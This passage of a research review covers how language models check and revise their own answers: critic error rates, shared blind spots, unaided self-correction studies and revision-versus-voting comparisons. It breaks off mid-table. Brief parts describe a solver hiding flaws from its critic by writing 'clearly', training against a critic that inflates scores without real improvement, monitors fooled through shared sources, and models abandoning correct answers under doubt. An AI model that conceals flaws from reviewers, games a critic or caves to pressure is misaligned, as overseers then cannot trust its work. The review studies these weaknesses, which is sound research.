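If $u$ and $d$ stay constant, they can be used to predict accuracy in later rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), by the same researchers, makes this assumption. The researchers measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five. The predicted curves fitted well across eight models and eight benchmarks, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. A solver that starts above $u/(u+d)$ will fall towards it, although the researchers call this value an upper bound.

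### From the critic's errors to the solver's gains

The rates $u$ and $d$ combine what the critic does with what the solver does. If the solver changes only rejected answers, then

$$u = (1-f)\,r, \qquad d = (1-t)\,h.$$

Here $r$ is the chance that revising a rejected wrong answer makes it correct, and $h$ is the chance that revising a rejected correct answer makes it wrong. If the critic rejects 40% of wrong answers and the solver fixes half of those, $u=0.2$. If the critic also rejects 10% of correct answers and the solver makes half of those wrong, $d=0.05$.

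When a solver is 90% accurate, this critic rejects 4 of the 10 wrong answers in every 100 and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Most of its rejections are therefore mistaken, even though it is much more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) warns that automatically revising answers based on such low-precision criticism can produce worse results than leaving them unchanged.

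False acceptance caps accuracy in RESTART because the loop stops once the critic accepts an answer. REVISE examines every answer again in every round, so the critic can catch flaws it missed earlier, but it may also reject a correct answer and cause it to be spoiled. With no false rejections, $d$ would be zero and accuracy would climb to 100%, even if the critic caught few flaws per round.

The usual refinement loop stops at the first acceptance, so both kinds of error matter. Let $x$ be the chance that it eventually returns a correct answer if the current one is correct, and $y$ the chance if the current one is wrong. With no limit on rounds,

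$$x = t + (1-t)\,[(1-h)x + hy], \qquad y = (1-f)\,[rx + (1-r)y].$$

For the example above, $x=0.96$ and $y=0.24$. A solver that starts at 50% ends at 60%, well below the 80% that REVISE would reach, because the critic accepts most wrong answers on its first check. A solver that starts at 90% ends at about 89%. Stopping early preserves wrong answers as well as correct ones, and the final accuracy now depends on the starting accuracy.

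*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested error correction separately from error detection by telling five models whether their answers to four-choice questions were wrong. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary self-reflection, by margins ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. Some of those corrections don't require understanding the error, since a model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time.

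Prompts can change both rates at once. When Yang and colleagues asked an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model the GSM8K questions again, $u$ was 44.9% and $d$ was 8.3%. Telling the model to look for errors raised $u$ to 47.9% and $d$ to 22.3%, which lowered the implied limit from 84% to 68%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered both rates and left the limit at about 84%.

### Why repeated checks can share a blind spot

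If a critic sometimes misses errors, a user could check each answer several times and accept it only if it passes every check. When the misses are independent, a critic that passes 10% of wrong answers will pass only 1% of them twice and 0.1% three times. But suppose 5% of wrong answers fall in a blind spot and always pass, and the rest pass by chance often enough that a single check still passes 10% of all wrong answers. More checks then bring the false acceptance rate closer to 5% but never below it. The table uses $p=0.2$ and $t=0.8$, and treats false rejections as independent.

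| Checks an answer must pass | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, independent misses | Accuracy of accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted, blind spot | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 67% | 10% | 67% |
| 2 | 64% | 1% | 94% | 5.3% | 75% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.1% | 99% | 5.0% | 72% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.001% | >99.9% | 5.0% | 62% |

When the critic has a blind spot, the second check helps but the third does harm, because it removes almost no more wrong answers and still rejects a fifth of the remaining correct ones.

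A majority vote among the checks rejects fewer correct answers, but it doesn't remove a blind spot either. Iyengar shows that extra votes lower the ceiling on accuracy exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. To test this, Iyengar drew each vote at random from eight language-model judges. On competition mathematics, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The final success rate barely changed. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote reinforces a mistake that most judges share. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

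A solver and critic are most likely to share a blind spot when they are the same model. If a model misses the negative root when it solves $x^2=9$, it may well miss it again when it checks the answer. Lu and colleagues found that self-checking brought the smallest gains of any pairing, and that gains shrank as the solver's and critic's answers became more alike. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. This held after the analysis accounted for lenient critics and for errors that are hard for any critic to catch.

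For this reason, the $f$ that matters is the rate at which the critic accepts this solver's actual errors, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) emphasises. Tests with planted errors can give very different results. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models. On school-level problems, 55% to 78% of the runs ended with a correct answer even though the mistake was still in the reasoning. When the models' own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right at most 11% of the time.

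A different model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives bounds on how often two critics accept the same wrong answer. If one accepts 10% of wrong answers and the other 20%, both accept between 2% and 10% of them, unless their errors are negatively correlated. The rate is 2% if their errors are independent, and 10% if the weaker critic accepts every wrong answer that the stronger one accepts, in which case adding the weaker critic catches no more wrong answers.

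Real models may share more errors than their separate origins suggest. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models which found that when two models both erred on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Critics that rely on the same evidence can also fail together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of systems that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors involved a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

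### How many rounds select for undetected flaws

A blind spot also changes which errors remain as the loop runs. Suppose that 100 drafts each contain a flaw, and that the critic can detect 90 of the flaws but not the other 10. If each round repairs half of the remaining detectable flaws, about 6 of those are left after four rounds, along with all 10 undetectable ones. Only about 16 drafts are still flawed, but the undetectable share has grown from 10% to 64%. The critic's false acceptance rate is therefore much higher on these drafts than on the original 100. A user who measured $f$ on first drafts would trust the final acceptances too much.

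Revision can also hide flaws from the critic. A solver might respond to criticism of a false step by replacing it with "clearly", or by moving the gap somewhere the critic doesn't check. If a fifth of the visible flaws in the example become hidden this way and the solver repairs the rest, 28 drafts will still be flawed when the critic accepts every draft. This can happen without the solver intending it, because the critic sends a draft back only while it can detect a flaw, whether the solver then repairs the flaw or hides it.

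*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models systems that learn from their verifier's decisions, and divides errors into those the verifier can detect and those it can't. Each round removes a fixed fraction of the detectable errors, so the total falls towards a floor set by the undetectable ones. Learning from detected errors may also remove some undetectable ones. But if the system trains on the answers the verifier accepts, false acceptances become training examples and reinforce the errors the verifier missed. The analysis assumes that the verifier's blind spot stays fixed, which the paper calls its least realistic assumption. Training against a critic applies the same selection to many more solutions, and can raise the critic's scores without improving the solutions.

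### Assumptions that real loops break

REVISE assumes that $u$ and $d$ stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues found that this roughly held in their experiments, where the model saw only its latest answer. In loops such as SETS, the model's behaviour can depend on all the earlier rounds. The easiest errors also tend to be corrected first, which lowers $u$ for those that remain. Li found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected more of their errors with each round, with GPT-3.5 reaching 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61% after three, whereas DeepSeek-Chat corrected 20% in the first round and no more after that. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, though the DeepSeek figures are based on only 30 errors.

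Constant rates also imply that accuracy moves steadily in one direction. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, refined several solutions in parallel and took a majority vote. With eight solutions from Ministral-8B, accuracy on one competition was 45% after two rounds, 35% after three, 42.5% after four and 40% after five. Each problem was worth 2.5 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the departure from a steady trend.

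A critic's error rates depend on the whole set-up, not only on the model. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a solution written by a Mistral model for each of 500 arithmetic problems, and Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Error rates can also change with the mix of problems. When Reitich used rates averaged over all difficulty levels to predict accuracy at a single level, the predictions were off by 7.1 percentage points on average. Using separate rates for each level roughly halved that error.

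RESTART assumes that every draw is independent, so rejecting one answer doesn't affect the quality of the next. A refined draft depends on the one before it, which is how loops settle into the attractors that Rance and colleagues observed. That dependence can also help in a way neither model captures. Both treat an answer as either right or wrong, so a revision that fixes two of the three gaps in a proof counts as no progress, even though it may make a correct proof much more likely in the next round. On problems that are solved piece by piece, $u$ could therefore start near zero and rise, and rates measured in the first round would underestimate what a longer loop can do.

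## What happens when a model reviews its answer without outside information

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether language models, using only their own judgement, could fix more mistakes in their answers than they introduced. After two rounds of review, every model was less accurate than before on every benchmark tested. Researchers have since found conditions under which unaided revision helps, but sampling more answers is often a better use of the same computation.

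### The 2023 experiment

Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which earlier work had reported large gains from self-correction. Besides GSM8K, these were CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts that the models had to recall from memory. A model answered each question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its context. It could repeat the last two steps once. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets, and the other models on 200 random questions from each. The HotpotQA set had 100 questions.

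One version of the loop used an answer key and stopped as soon as the model's answer was correct. In the other, the model had no key and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With answer key | Without key, one round | Without key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
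| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

When the answer key determines which answers a model revises, correct answers stay unchanged, so accuracy cannot fall. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so after a wrong first answer, guessing two of the other four at random would find the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors on this benchmark, only slightly better than guessing.

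GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved after one round of review without the answer key. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and that a request for review may push the model towards one of them. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo lost 1.5 points on the same benchmark, or three questions out of 200, which could be chance. Other wordings of the review request changed the size of the losses, but none produced a gain.

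GPT-4's result on GSM8K shows that a strong solver can spoil only a small share of its correct answers before review lowers its accuracy. GPT-4 started at 95.5%, and the limit $u/(u+d)$ is above that only if the repair rate $u$ is more than 21 times the spoiling rate $d$. It began with 191 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. With the answer key it repaired 4 of the 9, and at that rate, spoiling more than 4 of the 191 would lower its accuracy. Without the key, it had 183 correct answers after one round, a drop of four points. It must therefore have spoiled at least 8 and at most 17 of the 191, which is less than 10%.

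### Three faults in earlier comparisons

Huang and colleagues attributed the earlier gains from self-correction to the design of the experiments. Some studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, as Reflexion did for question answering.

Other experiments had compared methods that used unequal amounts of computation. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The original experiment compared a debate among three copies with a majority vote over three answers, even though each round of debate adds three more answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the debate with GPT-3.5 on the whole of GSM8K and counted every answer. One round of debate used six answers and reached 83.2%, while a vote over six independent answers reached 85.3%. After a second round, with nine answers each, debate reached 83.0% and voting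 reached 88.2%. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, so debate helped, but less than voting.

A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. In one of the Self-Refine tests, a model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts and was scored on the share it included. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback step included a check for missing ones. With these prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

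The conclusion covers only reasoning. A model may be able to recognize that a reply is rude or unsafe, and so improve it, even if it can't find a mistake in its own arithmetic.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed revision could mean that the model can't find its mistake or that it can't fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of shuffled objects. For four of the five tasks, annotators without specialist knowledge marked the first faulty step and agreed almost perfectly with each other. A program did this for most of the solutions to the fifth task.

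Five models then looked for the mistakes. A model got credit only for naming the exact step, or for correctly reporting that a solution had no mistake. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% when it judged each step with a plain yes or no. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 all scored below 25%.

More checking did not reliably help. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about each step, its score rose from 65.3% to 90.7% on the shuffled objects but fell from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction. Models that judged every step also reported mistakes in more of the solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgement is another chance for a false alarm. If a critic wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps and its errors were independent, it would pass a correct ten-step solution only 60% of the time.

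They then gave models the true location of the mistake and had them correct the solution from there. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, with little loss on solutions that were already right. This supports Samanta and colleagues' view that finding an error is harder than correcting it, at least on tasks this simple.

These detection scores don't directly measure self-checking, because PaLM 2 wrote all the solutions and most of the critics were other models. Naming the exact step that is wrong is also harder than judging whether a solution is wrong, but the models were not much better at the easier task. Calling every solution wrong would give a combined score (F1) of 78, and GPT-4's step-by-step judgements scored between 76 and 86, depending on the task.

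### Changing an answer because someone doubts it

Models can also abandon a correct answer without finding anything wrong with it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered classification questions and were then challenged with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" Every answer was challenged, right or wrong, so the challenge gave no information about whether the answer was correct. On average, across seven tasks and more than 67,000 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by 17 points.

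All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones. But because 88.4% of its original answers were correct, changing correct answers lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, while changing wrong ones could raise it by at most 3.5.

Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while saying "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Telling the model that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered accuracy about as much as the second challenge. The stronger challenges measure deference to the user as well as judgement, so "Are you sure?" is closer to a model reviewing its own work. Fine-tuning one small model, Mistral-7B, on artificial conversations of this kind reduced its drop in accuracy by 60%.

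A request for review can put similar pressure on a model even when no user objects. Zhang held the first answers of 11 models fixed and tried five revision instructions on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral instruction least. Instructions that pushed the model to change its answer made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

### Where self-correction has worked

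*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the conflicting results published up to May 2024. It found no convincing evidence that a model could correct itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to checking, such as those whose answer is a list of separate items that the model can check one at a time. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running its code, or had been fine-tuned for correction on a large amount of data.

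Much of the conflict came from studies that addressed different questions. Whether a model improved its first answer is a separate question from whether its final answer is better than another method would have produced with the same resources. Kamoi and colleagues also require the first answer to be the best the system could have given with those resources. If a model can search the web only while correcting itself, the comparison is unfair, because the model could have searched before answering. Running a program to find its bugs is fair, because the program must be written before it can be run.

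Later results are mixed, even without outside feedback. Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a benchmark of causal reasoning.

Some of the gains may come from weak first answers. Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain on GSM8K, but it started from only 17%. *Refining Over Resampling*, by Bilal and colleagues, reports that the same model solved 46% of MATH 500, a set of much harder competition problems, in a single attempt. Its first answers in Zhang's test were therefore probably well below its ability, and the second pass may simply have given it more room to work the problem out.

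Zhang also trained classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. The method failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, where revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7% but revising only the selected answers produced none of that gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

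How much unaided review helps also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers reports that *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found unaided review more useful for explicit requirements that a model can check than for open-ended reasoning. The survey also describes a study of literary translation in which refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with less improvement in faithfulness to the original. Papers on unaided self-correction have become rare, and most new systems use an outside signal such as a program's output or a retrieved document.

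### What newer models can do

Self-checking has improved unevenly since GPT-4. For SETS, Chen and colleagues measured how well several models from 2024 and 2025 judged their own solutions. They also measured how much two rounds of revision changed the models' accuracy. They prompted the models to list the requirements of the task and check each one. This suits planning problems, where accuracy rose for every model they tested. Results varied more on other tasks.

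In the table, AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, "code output" means predicting what a test of a program should return, and LiveBench is a set of logic and spatial puzzles. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers rejected | Rejected answers that were wrong | Change after one round | Change after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
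| MATH 500, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2 | 61.8 | 68.1 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| MATH 500, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 93.2 | 74.6 | 55.3 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| MATH 500, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.8 | 56.1 | 14.9 | −3.8 | −1.8 |
| AIME, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.3 | 71.7 | 89.2 | −5.0 | −1.7 |
| Code output, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 89.2 | +18.8 | +22.2 |
| Code output, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3 | 45.7 | 16.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| LiveBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 62.0 | 75.6 | +11.3 | +14.7 |

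Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern on MATH 500 as GPT-4 did on GSM8K. Its initial accuracy was 94.8%, more than five in six of the solutions it rejected were correct, and one round of revision lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. High initial accuracy makes some mistaken rejections likely, but it doesn't fully explain why Flash made so many, because Flash-Lite started almost as high and more than half of the solutions it rejected were wrong.

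Judging answers accurately did not guarantee improvement, either. On AIME, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught most of its errors and was nearly always right when it rejected an answer, but its accuracy still fell 5 points after one round. That is only three of 60 problems, so chance may explain the loss. The model also solved under a quarter of the problems, so it may have been unable to correct the answers it rejected. Mistaken rejections can also be harmless. On code output, most of the answers Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected were correct, yet its accuracy rose slightly, presumably because it often reached the same answer again.

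Chen and colleagues also compared the full SETS method, which votes over many refined solutions, with a plain vote that used the same number of tokens. SETS was more accurate in most cases, by up to 10.9%. The gain was small when the model judged or repaired its answers poorly, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on LiveBench.

Two features of this comparison favour SETS. For each budget, the researchers plotted the best result from all the settings they tried, and SETS had two settings to vary while voting had one. The main measure of compute also leaves out the tokens a model reads, and SETS requires the model to reread earlier attempts and critiques. The researchers also estimated the price and the number of model calls, and SETS kept its advantage when they counted calls.

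SETS also did not replace longer reasoning. With the same token budget, a model using SETS with its "thinking" mode off performed worse than the same model using voting with the mode on. Adding SETS to the thinking mode brought further gains.

### Revision and sampling at equal cost

*Refining Over Resampling*, published in August 2026, reports large gains from a similar method. The model puts each of eight solutions through four rounds of refinement before the vote. In each round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. Bilal and colleagues tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on five sets of competition mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 4.5 to 12.5 points higher than with a vote over eight unrefined solutions. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH 500.

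Both methods started from eight solutions, but refinement made 104 calls to the model and voting made 8. The researchers acknowledge that the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. If eight samples require eight times as much computation as one, their figures imply that refinement used about 6 times as much as voting for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 34 times as much for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

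Written criticism accounted for little of the gain. With the critique removed and the other steps kept, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH 500. Individual corrections were also unreliable, and for some models and rounds they introduced more errors than they fixed. Much of this damage didn't show in the final vote, because the correct answer can still win after one solution drops it if most of the others keep it.

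In one example, about the angles of a triangle, five of the eight solutions reached the right answer. The researchers present one of the five as a successful correction. In its critique, the model rightly objected to a faulty step but gave a mistaken reason, and in the rewritten solution it claimed that the wrong pair of angles was equal. The answer was correct before and after the rewrite, so a score based on final answers would not reflect any of this.

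Revision looks less useful in studies that give each method the same amount of compute. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism calls the model seven times, so *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares it with a vote among seven independent answers. For models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, both Self-Refine and Reflexion did worse than repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that voting also did better than repeated revision for models trained to reason at length, when tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. If this result holds more widely, some of the improvement that looks like self-correction comes from making another attempt.

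*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method, ARR, that asks the model to correct a solution, or to copy it exactly if nothing needs correcting. The revision step involves no randomness, so once the model returns an identical copy, further requests would return the same text. ARR then keeps that solution as one vote and starts a new solution. An identical copy shows that the model has no more changes to make, but the solution may still be wrong.

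Each method had the same budget of arithmetic operations, which covered every token it read or wrote. With the largest budget, ARR and voting were level on MATH 500 and two smaller sets of mathematics problems, while voting was ahead by up to 7.3 points on two other sets. The table shows the total changes across all problems and repeated runs on MATH 500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Solutions started per problem | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
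|---|---|---|---|
| ARR | 16.2 | 663 | 357 |
| Four revisions of every solution | 4.0 | 173 | 96 |
| Separate critique and correction, as in SETS | 14.8 | 244 | 258 |
| Repeated revision with random sampling | 4.0 | 218 | 278 |
| Voting without revision | 96.6 | 0 | 0 |

ARR corrected nearly twice as many answers as it made wrong, but it only tied with voting. Revision used so much of the budget that ARR collected about a sixth as many votes. Separate critiques did worse than a single request to correct the solution. Revising with random sampling did worst, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew.

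These equal-budget results come from small open models, which had their thinking modes turned off in the ARR tests. The SETS results include stronger models, but those models date from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 may fix wrong answers and spoil correct ones at quite different rates.

### When revising beats starting again

A simple calculation shows when revision has an advantage over voting. Suppose a user can make two more model calls after the first answer. The model could write one critique and one revision, or it could write two new answers and take a vote over all three. Assume that revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 5% of correct answers wrong. For the vote, assume the worst case, in which every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer.

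| Chance that one answer is correct | After one revision | After a vote over three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 97% |

Revision beats majority voting when the model usually makes the same mistake, because extra votes then reinforce it. Bilal and colleagues give the example of a MATH 500 problem about identifying the curve $(x/2-3)^2+y^2=10$. The curve is an ellipse because $x$ is divided by 2 and $y$ isn't, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B often took it for a circle. In a vote over 61 samples, "circle" won by 34 to 27.

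One of ARR's solutions also first answered "circle", and its first two revisions kept that answer. By the second revision, the solution correctly derived the equation of an ellipse but still concluded "circle" in its last lines. The third revision changed only the ending, to "ellipse". Revision could use the correct derivation, which a fresh attempt would have discarded. In ARR's final vote, "ellipse" won by 13 to 5.

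Revision helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Bilal and colleagues calculated a net repair rate, which is the number of answers repaired minus the number spoiled, divided by the number of revisions. Across their models and benchmarks, ARR beat voting by 1.3 points on average when this rate was above 0.25%. When the rate was negative, voting beat ARR by 8.7 points. On LiveBench's puzzles, voting was better for all five models they tested, by up to 20.4 points. A user who has a set of problems with known answers could measure the net repair rate before deciding whether to use revision.

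Tests of revision should count corrected reasoning separately from corrected formatting. In two tests with Gemma 4, ARR beat voting by 7.0 and 14.5 points, but only about 40% of the model's first solutions gave the final answer in the required format, while nearly all of its revised solutions did. A clearer first prompt might have produced the same improvement, as it did in Huang and colleagues' test with the missing concepts.

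Revision can also save time, even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because a model can confirm the unchanged opening of a solution in large blocks instead of writing it out again token by token. On part of MATH 500, ARR took a median of 78.5 seconds per problem, while voting took 176.5 seconds to reach the same accuracy with the same amount of computation. But when Bilal and colleagues limited the number of consecutive steps instead, voting matched ARR's accuracy with less than half the computation.

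## Why models miss errors in their own work that they catch elsewhere

A model may miss a mistake in its own solution because it doesn't know enough to recognize it. A different prompt won't help then, and the user needs a stronger critic or outside information. But the model may also have the knowledge and fail to use it, in which case changing how it reads the solution could be enough. For example, a model that accepts its own answer "$x = 3$" to $x^2 = 9$ has almost certainly learned that quadratic equations can have two roots, and might reject the same answer from a student. Most tests of self-correction can't distinguish these explanations because they record only that the model left the mistake in place.

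### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them. It shows a model the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and Tsui inserts the wrong answer into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The words are the same in both versions, and only the marker showing whose turn it is moves. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, it can't have lacked the knowledge.

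Let $a_{\text{user}}$ be the share of cases in which the model reaches the correct answer when the error is in the user's message, and $a_{\text{own}}$ the share when the error is in its own reply. Then

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

If a model corrects 80% of the errors when they are presented as the user's and 28% when they are presented as its own, the ratio is 0.35 and the blind spot is 65%. Dividing by $a_{\text{user}}$ keeps errors that the model can't correct in either place from inflating the result.

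Across 14 open models not trained in long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 solutions to GSM8K word problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems in which language models had made real mistakes. The table gives the average percentage of cases that ended with the correct answer.

| Type of error | In the model's own reply | In the user's message | In its own reply, followed by "Wait" |
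|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| Planted mistake in a word problem | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Real mistake in harder mathematics | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

The two versions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its authorship. The model has to respond to a wrong answer in a user's message, while a reply that already contains an answer looks finished. In Tsui's 1 + 1 example, the model ended its turn after the wrong answer, and neither version asked it to check anything. Part of the blind spot may therefore be that the model doesn't start a review. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate authorship from position, and limits the claim to the combination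 of the two.

### Getting a model to use what it knows

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words adds any mathematical information, so the models must already have been able to correct the errors.

Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, however, so a prompt that made a model doubt everything would score very well. The results show that "Wait" raises the share of wrong answers that models correct, but not how many correct answers it would lead them to make wrong. In the FlipFlop experiment, models changed correct answers as well as wrong ones after a short challenge that contained no information, and their overall accuracy fell.

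Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. In five widely used collections, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. A model trained on polished answers therefore has few examples of self-correction to learn from.

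To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the word problems, it corrected 1.9% of the errors in its own replies before the training and 36.3% afterwards. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so they probably taught the model a habit of correcting itself more than any missing mathematical facts. The 76% slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when the model gets worse at correcting the user's errors, and on the word problems that rate fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

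Tsui also changed the model's internal state directly, after recording that state as the model read each error in both positions and averaging the difference between the two. Subtracting a multiple of that difference while Llama-3.1-8B read an error in its own reply raised its correction rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" helped more but barely moved the model's state in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

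### Errors the models made themselves

All of these figures come from errors that someone else inserted into the model's output. Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion weights had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if the user had written them. The models reached the correct answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the mistakes GPT-4.1 had planted in word problems when those mistakes appeared in the user's message, but only 6.4% of its own mistakes from another set of mathematics problems. Some problems in the second set were at olympiad level, but even without them Qwen corrected only 12.5% of 64 errors. The planted mistakes were often in problems that Qwen could solve, while its own mistakes were by definition in places where it had already failed once.

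Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. Missing knowledge could explain the remaining 89% to 96%, but the test can't show how much. A model had to reach the correct answer to get credit, so an error it noticed but couldn't repair counts as a miss. Conversely, some successes may have been fresh attempts that happened to come out right, without the model recognising what was wrong.

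So the 64.5% is evidence that the blind spot exists, but it is a poor guide to how many more errors a model would catch if a user presented its work as someone else's. For these small models, the extra share of real errors caught this way looks modest. It could be larger for leading models, which have more knowledge to draw on, but Tsui did not test them on their own errors.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

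A user can apply the same idea by pasting the finished work into a new conversation, so that the model no longer sees it as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten each of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five inserted errors. The same model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. The score, F1, combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. All figures are percentages.

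| Condition | What the reviewer saw | Errors found | Reports that were real errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
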